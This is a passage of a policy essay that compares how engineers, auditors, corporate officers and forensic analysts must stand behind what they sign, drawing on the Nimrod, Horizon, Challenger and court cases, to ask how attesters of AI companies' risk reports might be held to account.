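Haddon-Cave also blamed the way the ministry and its contractors used safety cases. They assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so they treated its safety case as a form to fill in. In a 2013 speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he recalled that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper saying the aircraft was safe. The London Review of Books compares this with the food safety plan of a butcher whose errors caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher had claimed to cool meat at a physically impossible speed, and the health officers who inspected him did not notice.

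Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in regulation that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to start from the ways the system could cause harm. Her objection is more basic than Haddon-Cave's because it applies even to diligent authors, whereas most of the problems he criticized could be avoided by doing the work properly.

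Defenders of safety cases reply that gaps are harder to see under the alternatives. Kelly (2011), a University of York researcher who developed a widely used notation for safety cases, pointed out that developers know more about their products than regulators do. When the evidence is scattered and the argument is only implicit, a regulator can't easily tell whether something is missing. Kelly added that people increasingly considered some existing forms of assurance too indirect, particularly for software. Defenders can also argue that the Nimrod safety case was badly written and hardly read, so the fault lies more with the people who wrote and signed it than with safety cases in general.

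Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and improve them. He recommended that the ministry write them in-house and call them "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities he wanted, including that they be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. The British military still uses safety cases for its aircraft, and its manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

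The defenders seem right that an explicit argument gives a critic something to attack. But this helps only if someone does criticize it, and Leveson's point suggests that the people who wrote the argument will be poor critics of it. AI developers that write their own safety cases already meet the demand for home-grown ones. If the length of Anthropic's August risk report is typical, they are further from meeting the demand for succinct ones.

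The Ministry of Defence has also been confident too early, despite guidance. Lynch (2026), in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, reported in November on an armoured vehicle that the ministry had signed off as operationally ready. The review found serious safety failures and said that soldiers had raised problems but were not listened to.

### Fujitsu's witness statements

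Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch for theft or false accounting. Fujitsu staff provided the transaction records for these trials and signed witness statements to go with them.

Many of the statements contained a standard paragraph declaring that, to the best of the signer's knowledge, the system had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault had not affected the records. The wording came from a legal requirement that Parliament had abolished in 1999. From then on, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise, so in practice a sub-postmaster had to find a fault in a system that only Fujitsu could inspect.

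Some signers had only extracted records from an archive. They could vouch that they had extracted the right records and copied them correctly, but the standard paragraph also covered the reliability of the whole system over months of trading. To vouch for that, a signer needed to know which bugs Fujitsu had found and whether any of them had reached the branch in question.

About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. A Fujitsu security analyst had included the standard paragraph in his statement for that trial. Under cross-examination, he denied that the company had a "party line" for such statements. The judge compared the analyst's statement with Fujitsu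 statements from 2010, found the same wording, and concluded that the analyst had sought to mislead him.

If a defence lawyer in one of the earlier prosecutions had asked a signer how they knew that Horizon was working, the answer would probably have shown that the paragraph was borrowed. That would have removed a false reassurance, though it would not have revealed the bugs.

The trial of Seema Misra in October 2010 shows that cross-examination may achieve little without records. The main prosecution witness on Horizon was Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had helped build it and understood it far better than the people who extracted data. Misra had her own expert, and her barrister cross-examined Jenkins, but the jury convicted her. Shortly before the trial, Jenkins had written an internal note about a bug that affected branch accounts, but the jury never heard about it. The Court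 of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

Unlike Misra's lawyers in 2010, the lawyers in 2019 had Fujitsu's own logs of known errors, so they could ask what a particular bug had done. Misra's barrister could only ask in general terms whether Horizon was reliable, and be told that it was. Someone who questions an AI developer's attester without seeing the failed tests and incident records would be in much the same position.

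Jenkins later gave evidence to the public inquiry for four days, the longest questioning any of its witnesses had faced, according to the BBC's *What we learned from IT expert at Post Office inquiry*. He still described Horizon as reliable overall, thought Fujitsu had fixed bugs quickly, and disputed some of the court's findings. He may have been sincere. An expert can know a system thoroughly and still misjudge how often it fails, especially if they helped build it.

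The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions about the statements. Its first volume, published in July 2025, deals mainly with the victims' suffering and compensation. In that volume, the inquiry also found that Fujitsu employees had known that the system was "afflicted by bugs, errors and defects" and that Post Office officials should have known, as City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reported. In mid-November 2026 the inquiry was still giving people it intends to criticise a chance to respond, and it plans to publish the remaining volumes together. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

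### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The engineers did understand the danger and had to defend their view under hard questioning the night before, but the launch went ahead.

The danger came from rubber seals, called O-rings, in the joints of the booster rockets. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back, so hot gas could escape through a joint before the seal closed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest earlier launch, which had shown the worst leakage past a seal. The forecast for the morning put the seals below freezing.

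NASA managers challenged the recommendation in a telephone conference. They argued, among other things, that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. The objection was fair, and the engineers had no conclusive answer. Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission on the accident that this time they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

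Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk among themselves. One of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend a launch, and the engineers had no vote. Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president, signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site had declined to sign it.

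The page Kilminster signed contained many of the reasons for worry. It said that the seals would be harder and 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight, and that more gas might get past the first seal. It also said that the temperature data were not conclusive and that the second seal would hold. NASA's managers had demanded proof from the engineers who wanted to wait, but did not press Thiokol for proof that the second seal would work in such cold.

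They also missed the most useful question, which was how warm it had been on the flights without seal damage. The answer would have given the engineers their strongest argument that evening. The engineers had shown temperatures only for flights with seal damage, and in those data the link with cold looked weak. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found that seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above (15 percent) and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

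The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute. The commission thought they would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. They could have found out by asking whether any of Thiokol's engineers had objected, which required no understanding of rubber. The head of an AI company could likewise ask whether any of the people who ran the tests had objected.

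A committee of the House of Representatives also investigated the accident, and the online archive Reports that Matter has republished its report. The committee disagreed with the commission's emphasis on communication and blamed the accident on poor technical decisions by NASA and its contractors over several years. NASA had kept flying although it knew the seals were being damaged. If the committee was right, better questions on the evening before launch might have saved the crew, but NASA should have dealt with the joint long before.

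A duty to answer questions would not alone have changed anything at Thiokol, where the engineers answered them for hours. The rule would also have to assign the burden of proof. An approver would repeat NASA's mistake by letting a release go ahead unless the AI developer's staff who doubt the model is safe can prove that it is dangerous.

### What cases that ended badly can prove

Investigators studied these sign-offs because serious harm followed, so the cases can't show how often an uninformed signature leads to harm. Suppose that in eight out of ten engineering disasters, the person who signed had not checked the work. That would be strong evidence against signing unchecked work if only one in ten signers of successful projects had done the same, but no evidence if eight in ten had. We don't know the rate for successful projects because they don't get investigations like the 27-day hearing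 into the walkway collapse.

The Hyatt case offers a little of this missing evidence. A third walkway in the lobby did not fall, but its connections also did not meet the building code, and the court recorded that it had a "high probability" of failing during the life of the building. Some careless signatures therefore look harmless only because nobody has examined the work they approved.

Hindsight also makes the right question look easier to find than it was. We now know to ask about the fourth-floor connections, hazard H73 and the undamaged flights, but a questioner at the time would have had hundreds of connections or hazards to choose from and limited time. The general questions that would have helped, such as "may I see the calculation?" and "did anyone object?", are better evidence for a duty to answer, because a person could have asked them without knowing where the fault was.

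When a question catches a fault in time, the public may never find out. In 1978 a student's question led the engineer William LeMessurier to recheck the Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped to design. He found that strong winds could bring it down. Welders reinforced the joints at night, and the public learned of the problem only in 1995, from an article in *The New Yorker*.

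## How do engineering and auditing tie a signature to knowledge?

Engineering and auditing both have rules against the kind of signature that Jack Gillum put on the Hyatt Regency drawings. In California, an engineer who signs a design must be able to answer another engineer's questions about it. American audit regulators rely more on written records and do not accept an auditor's word in place of a missing record. Company executives who certify financial statements face a weaker test, because they vouch for the figures only as far as their own knowledge goes.

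### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is the degree of control over work, and knowledge of it, that an engineer must have before sealing it. In the California Code of Regulations, *Responsible Charge* (rule 404.1) defines it partly by requiring the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from people licensed in the relevant branch of engineering and fully competent in the field. The questions concern engineering decisions made during the signer's time on the project and should be detailed enough to "leave little question as to the engineer's technical knowledge".

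Under the rule, a questioner might ask about, for example, the design criteria, the methods of analysis, the methods of manufacture and construction, the choice of materials and systems, the economics of other solutions, or environmental considerations. The signer should also be able to explain how much control they had over the work and how they used it. For a footbridge, a colleague could ask what crowd weight the engineer assumed and why they rejected a cheaper type of support. Someone who had read only a summary might know the first answer but would probably struggle with the second.

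The signer only has to show that he or she made the decisions, or reviewed and approved them, and knew enough about the project to do so. The signer does not have to "defend decisions as in an adversarial situation", so an engineer can pass with a design that the questioner would never have chosen. This makes the test fairer to people who are bad at arguing, but it also lets a knowledgeable engineer with a mistaken belief pass. Fujitsu's Gareth Jenkins, for instance, might have passed such a test on Horizon.

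California's rules also cover an engineer who leaves before a project is finished, or whose old design a firm wants to adapt to a new site. A successor can take over, but must have the required control, accept responsibility for the engineering decisions and be able to answer the same kind of questions. Saying "my predecessor dealt with that" is not enough. The first engineer generally remains responsible for his or her own part. Under a similar rule, a new safety officer at an AI company would have to learn the reasons behind a half-finished risk assessment before signing it.

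Large organisations have to decide which of many engineers should sign. As acting chief engineer of California's transportation department, Berry (2022) explained its policy in *Seal, Signature, and Roles and Responsibilities of Registered/Licensed Professionals on Project Plans*. Seniority alone does not entitle anyone to seal a plan, because responsible charge does not mean management control. The project engineer is the lowest-level registered civil engineer in responsible charge of the project. The professional with the relevant expertise signs each sheet of the plans. Whoever coordinated the package signs the title sheet, which the department does not consider an engineering document because it shows no engineering work.

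Anthropic does roughly the reverse with its risk reports. If it followed the department's policy, specialists would sign the August report's sections on misalignment, automated research and weapons, and the chief executive might sign only the cover.

A practical weakness of Rule 404.1 is that it requires engineers to be able to answer questions but doesn't require anyone to ask them. The test is for evaluating whether an engineer was in responsible charge, which probably happens mostly after a complaint. The penalty can also be small. Records of the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing describe a 1986 case in which North Carolina's board reprimanded an engineer and fined him $300 for sealing water pipe plans he had neither prepared nor supervised.

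### Sealing other people's work

No chief engineer of a large firm can personally design everything the firm builds. The Board of Ethical Review of the U.S. National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered several times how much of other people's work an engineer may seal. Its opinions interpret the society's code of ethics, not state law.

The chief engineer in NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, known as Case 86-2, had too many projects to check each design in detail. He helped set the concept and requirements, looked at parts of the design as it progressed, and answered technical questions. He sealed the plans because he trusted the people he had hired. The board held that sealing the plans this way was unethical.

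Many engineers objected that firms commonly worked this way. NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* recounts that the board softened its position in Case 90-6, reasoning that the code should not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard". An engineer could now seal others' plans after checking and reviewing them "in some detail". The board called this a clarification, not a reversal. The revised standard still excludes a seal given purely on trust, but honest engineers could disagree widely about how detailed the review must be.

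In a later case, NSPE applied the softer rule to fieldwork. Technicians inspected a fuel company's sites without an engineer, took samples and photographs, and drafted reports. The board allowed the engineer in charge to certify the evaluations after a careful and detailed review, because engineers customarily use technicians in this way. By the same reasoning, an attester would not have to run an AI company's tests personally if they directed the work and examined the material closely.

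But reviewing the finished product is not always enough. In *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, a public agency chose how to repair each section of its underground pipes and hired a firm to turn those choices into drawings. The firm's engineer was qualified to design such repairs, but the agency had not given the firm data on the pipes' condition. The engineer could therefore check that the drawings matched the agency's instructions, but not that the repairs would work. The board said it would be unethical for the engineer to seal the drawings.

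NSPE's 2019 position statement is even stricter. Under it, an engineer who reviews documents that others have prepared, without having been involved in the design, is not in responsible charge. California's phrase "reviewed and approved" seems less strict. By NSPE's standard, Anthropic's two approvers would be in responsible charge of a risk report only if they had also directed the assessment before receiving the draft.

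Sometimes documents do not show whether a signer was involved in the work. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* concerns a machine with electrical, mechanical and structural parts. A building manager, herself an engineer, had followed the design closely and knew who had worked on it. The state's approval then listed a design professional she had never heard of, from a firm that specialised in electrical work. NSPE's board could not tell whether he had stamped the design without examining it, since he might have studied it without her knowledge. It told her to ask him and his client about his role, and to consider a complaint depending on what she learned.

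The same opinion describes a 1964 case in which a health department had its assistant engineers sign an absent superior's name on plans the superior had never seen. The board thought that an assistant who took sole responsibility for a decision should sign alone, which would have shown readers whom to question.

### The second partner

A listed company hires an outside firm to audit its accounts, and a senior accountant called the engagement partner leads the work. British partners sign the audit report in their own names, while American partners sign the firm's name. Since 31 January 2017, American firms have had to disclose the partner's name on a separate form filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

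The PCAOB had first considered requiring a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the six years of argument that followed. An investors' group supported the signature. Accounting firms objected that partners already felt accountable, that signing would expose them to more lawsuits, and that readers might mistake a team's audit for one person's work. The PCAOB adopted the separate form as a compromise.

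Before an audit firm can release its report, a second partner or someone of equivalent standing must approve it. Under PCAOB's *AS 1220*, this reviewer must be competent to lead the audit, and normally may not have led either of the previous two. The reviewer reads the team's records and discusses with the engagement partner and the team such matters as how large an error would have to be to matter, where the risk of fraud was greatest, and whether the team consulted others on contentious issues. The reviewer may approve the report only if, after taking due professional care, he or she knows of no significant deficiency, such as insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion.

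Before every audit report, a qualified colleague discusses the work with the signers and can stop the report. Of the routine checks in engineering or auditing, this comes closest to making signers defend their work. The people at Anthropic who comment on a draft risk report have no such veto. But the audit reviewer is usually a partner in the firm that earns the fee, and a reviewer who asks few questions is less likely to learn of a deficiency.

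In 2022 the PCAOB criticised 42 percent of the firms it inspected over their quality reviews, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB*. The share of audits with poor reviews could be lower, because a large firm could be counted for a single one. The number of American firms in global networks with such a deficiency also rose by 33 percent in a year, but the PCAOB counts only about six of these firms, so the number probably rose from three to four. Still, the figures suggest that requiring a discussion does not ensure thorough questioning.

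### Why auditors must write it down

PCAOB inspectors examine a selection of audits after the firms have issued their reports. They did not see the work done, and some of the audit team have often moved on by then, so they depend on the records.

PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires audit records to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An "experienced auditor" here has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the company's industry and its accounting issues. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026 and keeps this requirement.

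Auditors must also keep significant evidence that contradicts their conclusions, and record disagreements and how they resolved them. A team member who still disagrees at the end should document that. Under a similar rule, the file sent to NASA would have included the Morton Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger, but senior officials would have seen them only if they read the file.

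The team must complete the file within 14 days of the report's release, down from 45 days previously (Federal Register, 2024). The firm must then keep the file for seven years without deleting anything. It can add material but must record the date, the reason and who prepared it, so an auditor cannot secretly improve the records before an inspection.

If a record is missing, the auditor must prove in some other way that the team did the work. Under the PCAOB's rule, "oral explanation alone does not constitute persuasive other evidence", though an auditor may use it to clarify written evidence. In the background to the original standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), the regulator complained that oral explanations take time and are sometimes inaccurate, and noted that the people who know the answers may have left.

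The PCAOB had proposed a stricter rule, adapted from California law, that presumed an auditor who kept no record of the work had not done it unless the auditor could prove otherwise. Critics objected that nobody could overturn this presumption if an explanation could never be sufficient proof. The PCAOB dropped the presumption but kept the rule on oral explanations. California applies such a presumption to accountants, but expects its engineers to answer questions about their work.

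Other critics warned that auditors would write more without auditing better. The PCAOB answered that auditors need not record every conversation or preliminary conclusion. This is sensible, but it means the file can omit some of what a questioner would most like to know. If a partner first thought a client's estimate was too optimistic and later accepted it, the file has to contain the final conclusion and the evidence for it, but might not show what changed the partner's mind.

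Goldman, Landes and Mayes, writing about a separate American standard with a similar rule, report that inspectors commonly found auditors using oral explanations in place of missing records. The peer reviewers who checked those auditors did the same.

A good file lets an outsider check an audit without relying on the partner's memory or honesty. It is weaker evidence that the partner understood the audit, because a capable team can assemble an excellent file for a partner who only skims it. The second partner's discussion is a better check on the partner's understanding.

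### Executives who certify the accounts

Chief executives and finance chiefs have had to sign the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates on company reports since August 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the wording in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Each officer states that he or she has reviewed the report. Each also states that, "based on his or her knowledge", the report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and its financial information fairly presents the company's condition.

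Those words protect an officer who honestly knows little, but the officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's procedures for gathering and disclosing information, that they designed these procedures so that important information would reach them, and that they evaluated the procedures within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An officer who says he did not know about a large fraud therefore has to explain why a system designed to inform him failed.

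The SEC did not prescribe how officers should carry out their review. Many large companies use sub-certifications, in which the heads of divisions and their finance staff sign statements about their own figures, and the next level up relies on those statements. The people at the bottom of this chain are close to the facts, and the chain makes it easy to find out who vouched for a particular number.

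A chain of signatures can still give false comfort to the chief executive. Suppose ten managers each sign for one part of the accounts, and each has a 98 percent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82 percent. A chief executive who adds an eleventh signature without checking anything does not raise that chance. The chain also fails if the managers take part in the fraud.

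The law mostly punishes officers for what they knew. The criminal penalties in a separate section of the act apply to an officer who knowingly certifies a report that falls short of the requirements, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002). Two federal appeals courts also made it harder for investors to use the certificates in fraud suits by holding that an officer's signature alone was not enough to support a strong inference of guilty knowledge, according to another law firm, Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020).

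Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Prosecutors accused him of masterminding a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, PBS reported, including five former chief financial officers who testified against him. Scrushy did not testify. His lawyers argued that the others had committed the fraud without his knowledge, and in June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. A former prosecutor told CNN/Money (2005) that this was probably the first time "I didn't know" had worked for a chief executive. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom had tried the same defence a few months earlier and been convicted.

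The acquittal is weak evidence about the certification rule itself. Legal analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that the rule was the basis for only one of the counts and was not central to the case. But the acquittal does show how a defence of ignorance can work for someone who signed.

Scrushy did have to answer questions when HealthSouth's shareholders sued him in a state court. He testified that he had known nothing of the fraud until the FBI raided the company in 2003, and he blamed his finance chiefs, according to Courthouse News' *Scrushy Testifies at Civil Trial*. But Judge Allwin Horn found that Scrushy "knew of and participated in" the false reports, according to Claims Journal (2009). Horn ordered him to pay $2.87 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Judge Orders Ex-HealthSouth Exec. to Pony Up $2.87B*. Alabama's highest court rejected his appeal in January 2011, according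 to The Birmingham News' *Appeal denied* (2011).

The different result can't be credited to the questioning alone. The civil claim had only to be more likely true than not, whereas the criminal charges had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge rather than a jury decided the civil case. Saying "I didn't know" helped Scrushy in the criminal trial, but an engineer who gave that answer about a sealed design would have failed California's test.

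### Questions from shareholders

Australia's Corporations Act 2001 gives shareholders a right to question auditors. The auditor of a listed company must attend the annual general meeting. An audit firm must send either the lead auditor or a suitably qualified member of the audit team who can answer questions about the audit. The chair must allow shareholders a reasonable opportunity to ask about the conduct of the audit, the auditor's report, the company's accounting policies and the auditor's independence. Shareholders can also submit written questions up to five business days before the meeting.

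The law therefore bars the firm from sending a lawyer or press officer who took no part in the audit. An AI company can presumably send either to a structured dialogue with the European Commission.

In the United States, a partner may choose to attend company meetings and take questions. For the 2016 meetings, Cunningham and colleagues searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies and found 218 with archived meeting material. Of those companies, 167 named the audit partner in the material.

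Most shareholders are poorly placed to question an audit partner. They have not seen the working papers and may not know enough accounting to follow up on a vague answer. Seema Misra's barrister was in much the same position with Horizon. The meeting also takes place after the partner has signed. The prospect of questions may still make partners prepare better, but the right to ask them is more useful to a large investor with its own accountants than to a small shareholder.

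### Do named signatures improve the work?

Researchers have studied names and signatures in auditing in some detail, partly because several countries introduced them on a known date. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they look for indirect signs in the accounts, commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as unpaid invoices. Unusually large accruals may mean that managers are manipulating the results.

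Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the British rule, which applied to financial years ending in April 2009 or later. They compared companies before and after the change, and against matched companies in the United States and other European countries. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Meeting a threshold can be a sign that managers have adjusted profits to reach it. Auditors issued more reports with reservations, and audit fees rose. In the comparison with matched companies, the rule was associated with a fall of 0.041 in the measure of accruals, across 2,104 observations.

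The American rule did not produce a similar result. The American study, which Li also worked on, examined audit reports from the rule's first five months in 2017. Its main samples covered 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. A simple comparison with the year before showed smaller abnormal accruals, a lower estimated risk of misstatement and higher fees, but also more opinions on companies' internal controls that appeared to be wrong.

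Cunningham and colleagues then checked whether the new rule had caused these changes. Their two main comparison groups were companies that had already named their audit partner at the annual meeting and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Eight of nine measures of audit quality now showed no significant effect. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings more quickly. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but not relative to the other group.

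The whole difference from Britain is unlikely to be due to the study being too small to detect a real effect. In one comparison of abnormal accruals, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British estimate was a fall more than twice the size of the largest fall in that interval.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reported better quality, higher fees and faster audits in the first year of the American rule. But Cunningham and colleagues criticised an earlier version of that work for comparing only one year with the next. Another change in 2017 could have produced the improvement, so the result from Cunningham and colleagues is more convincing.

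A British partner personally signs the report that investors read, whereas an American partner's name appears on a form that the firm can file up to 35 days after the report becomes public. This difference may matter because, as the PCAOB originally argued, signing could make people more careful. American partners also already faced more lawsuits, so they may have had less room to improve. Dutch evidence, however, counts against a strong effect of signing itself. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) studied the introduction of personal signatures in the Netherlands, and Cunningham and colleagues summarise its result as no substantial change in quality.

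Naming people can also make them unhelpfully cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the American rule, auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive, and their false alarms rose correspondingly. A signer who refuses more often without getting better at spotting trouble protects themselves more than the reader.

Newer studies find that investors do use the names. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (Abbott, Barber and colleagues, 2023) studied a scandal at the audit firm KPMG. The firm's overall reputation did not suffer, but audits led by partners who might have been involved did. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (Daniel Aobdia and two colleagues, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) examined what happened when a company had to correct its past accounts. Shares in the same partner's other clients underperformed those of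 other affected companies by an average of 0.86 percentage points. For a client worth $1 billion, that is a relative loss of $8.6 million.

The benefit of naming signers depends on their having a track record. Investors can learn from an audit partner's errors because partners audit several companies and companies publish corrections. An AI company's attester signs only a few documents a year, and the public may never learn that a risk assessment was wrong if the harm does not happen.

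Studies disagree on whether share prices react when executives certify their companies' accounts. On 27 June 2002, before Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their figures by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant share price reaction when officers certified, and none just after the deadline at companies whose officers had not certified. Haslem said the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Yeager 2007, *FSU researcher*). *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), by contrast, found that share prices rose on average when officers certified, and interpreted the rise as the value of the added assurance.

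Even if the more favourable paper is right, it shows only that investors found the certificates reassuring. Share prices don't measure whether the officers understood the accounts. The studies of audit partners have a similar limit, since none compares partners who could explain an audit with partners who could not. They test whether being named makes partners more careful, whereas California requires that a signer be able to answer questions.

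### What the professions disagree about

Engineering and auditing disagree most clearly about how much a signer's answers prove. A Californian engineer shows responsible charge by answering a colleague's questions, whereas for an American auditor an answer with no record behind it proves almost nothing. Answers are good evidence of what an engineer understands now, but a fluent engineer could describe a calculation that nobody made. An auditor's file is good evidence that somebody did the work, but not that the partner understood it. Someone who wanted to know both whether the work behind an AI risk report was done and whether the signer understood it would need to read the records and then talk to the signer.

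Engineering and auditing also differ on who should sign. California's transportation department has the lowest-level engineer in responsible charge sign, because that person made the decisions. Sarbanes-Oxley puts the duty on the most senior officers, who can change how the company works and have the most to lose. AI companies mostly follow the second approach, so their attester has the power to stop a release, but outsiders have less reason to expect that the attester can explain the tests.

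Engineers can divide a project and seal their own parts, whereas an audit partner gives one opinion on the whole. Dividing the work makes it easier to find a competent signer for each part, but a fault can lie in how the parts fit together. Four specialists could each sign honestly for one of Anthropic's four lines of evidence against hidden misalignment without any of them considering whether all four could fail together. NSPE's code allows one engineer to take responsibility for coordinating an entire project if qualified engineers have sealed each segment. The coordinator of an AI risk report would need to be able to explain how the four lines of evidence depend on each other, which would take more knowledge than signing a title sheet requires.

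## What must an expert do in court to stand behind a report?

In an American criminal trial, a prosecutor usually can't prove a laboratory result with a signed report alone. If the defendant objects, the analyst who did the test must come to court and answer questions. American audit regulators, by contrast, distrust an auditor's answer when no record supports it.

The rule comes from the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment, which gives an accused person the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against him". For some decades a judge could admit an absent witness's statement if it seemed reliable enough, but the Supreme Court ended this practice in 2004 in Crawford v. Washington. It held that the Clause requires reliability to be tested by cross-examination, which is questioning by the opposing party before the judge and jury. The rule covers a statement only if its main purpose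 was to provide evidence for a prosecution (lawyers call such statements "testimonial") and the prosecutor uses it to prove that its contents are true.

### A certificate without its author

In 2001 Boston police arrested Luis Melendez-Diaz and found 19 small plastic bags hidden in the police car that had taken him to the station. At his trial the prosecution submitted three certificates that analysts at a state laboratory had sworn before a notary. The certificates gave the weight of the seized bags and stated that the substance contained cocaine, but did not describe the tests. The jury convicted him.

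In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a criminal defendant had a right to cross-examine the analysts whose lab reports were used against him. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that the defence did not know which tests the analysts had run, whether those tests were routine, or whether reading the results took skills the analysts might lack. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing did not need to be checked by cross-examination. Scalia answered that law enforcement agencies run most forensic laboratories, that analysts can feel pressure to help the prosecution, and that some had reported results of tests they never performed. He accepted that other methods might sometimes check a test better, but wrote that the Constitution guarantees cross-examination.

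Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the same laboratory, later committed such fraud. In 2012 she admitted reporting results for drug samples she had not tested, and in 2017 Massachusetts courts dismissed more than 21,000 cases. She had testified at many trials, but cross-examination had not exposed her.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, asked which person the defendant should question. In a routine drug test, one person may run the sample through a machine, a second may interpret the printout and a third may calibrate the machine. A fourth, perhaps the laboratory's director, certifies that the others followed procedure. Kennedy thought the director was arguably the most effective person to question, because the director knows how the office departs from its procedures and which analysts have caused problems before. This is a good reason to question the head of an AI company as well as the testers,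 though a director or chief executive usually can't say what happened in a particular test.

Kennedy also feared that requiring analysts to testify would overburden them. Philadelphia prosecuted 25,000 drug crimes in 2007 and had 18 drug analysts. If 5 percent of the cases went to trial, each analyst would have to testify more than 69 times a year. He thought a new test would catch errors better than questioning an analyst who performs hundreds of tests a year and will not remember the one at issue. Melendez-Diaz had not disputed that the substance was cocaine.

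The majority considered these figures unrealistic because most defendants do not contest such results. Many states also have notice-and-demand laws, under which the prosecution announces that it will use a report and the defendant has a fixed time to demand that the analyst testify. If the defendant misses the deadline, the report is admissible without any witness, as Dixon explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony*.

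### A colleague in the analyst's place

Prosecutors in New Mexico tried to use a blood-alcohol report without calling the analyst who had certified it. Donald Bullcoming had driven into the back of a pickup truck in 2005, and Curtis Caylor, a laboratory analyst, certified that Bullcoming's blood contained 0.21 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for the more serious drink-driving charge. On the day of the trial, the prosecution announced that Caylor was on unpaid leave, without saying why. It called his colleague Gerasimos Razatos, who knew the machine and the procedures but had neither watched nor reviewed the test.

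New Mexico's highest court accepted Razatos as a substitute on the grounds that Caylor had merely copied a number from a machine. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), another five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Caylor had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the report, and that he had followed the protocol. He had left the space for remarks blank, which indicated that nothing had happened to affect the result. Razatos could not vouch for any of this. He conceded at trial that you can't know whether a colleague followed the protocol every time unless you watch. He also did not know why Caylor was on leave, and the defence would have wanted to find out whether the reason was incompetence or dishonesty.

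A score in an AI evaluation report depends on similar facts, such as whether the model had the tools it needed and whether anyone counted a crashed run as a failure by the model. An executive can know how such tests normally work without knowing these facts about the test in the report.

The majority conceded that Caylor probably would not have remembered the test, but said counsel could still have questioned him about his skill, care and honesty. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added, in a part of the opinion that only Scalia joined, that the state could have asked Razatos to retest the stored blood and testify about his own result.

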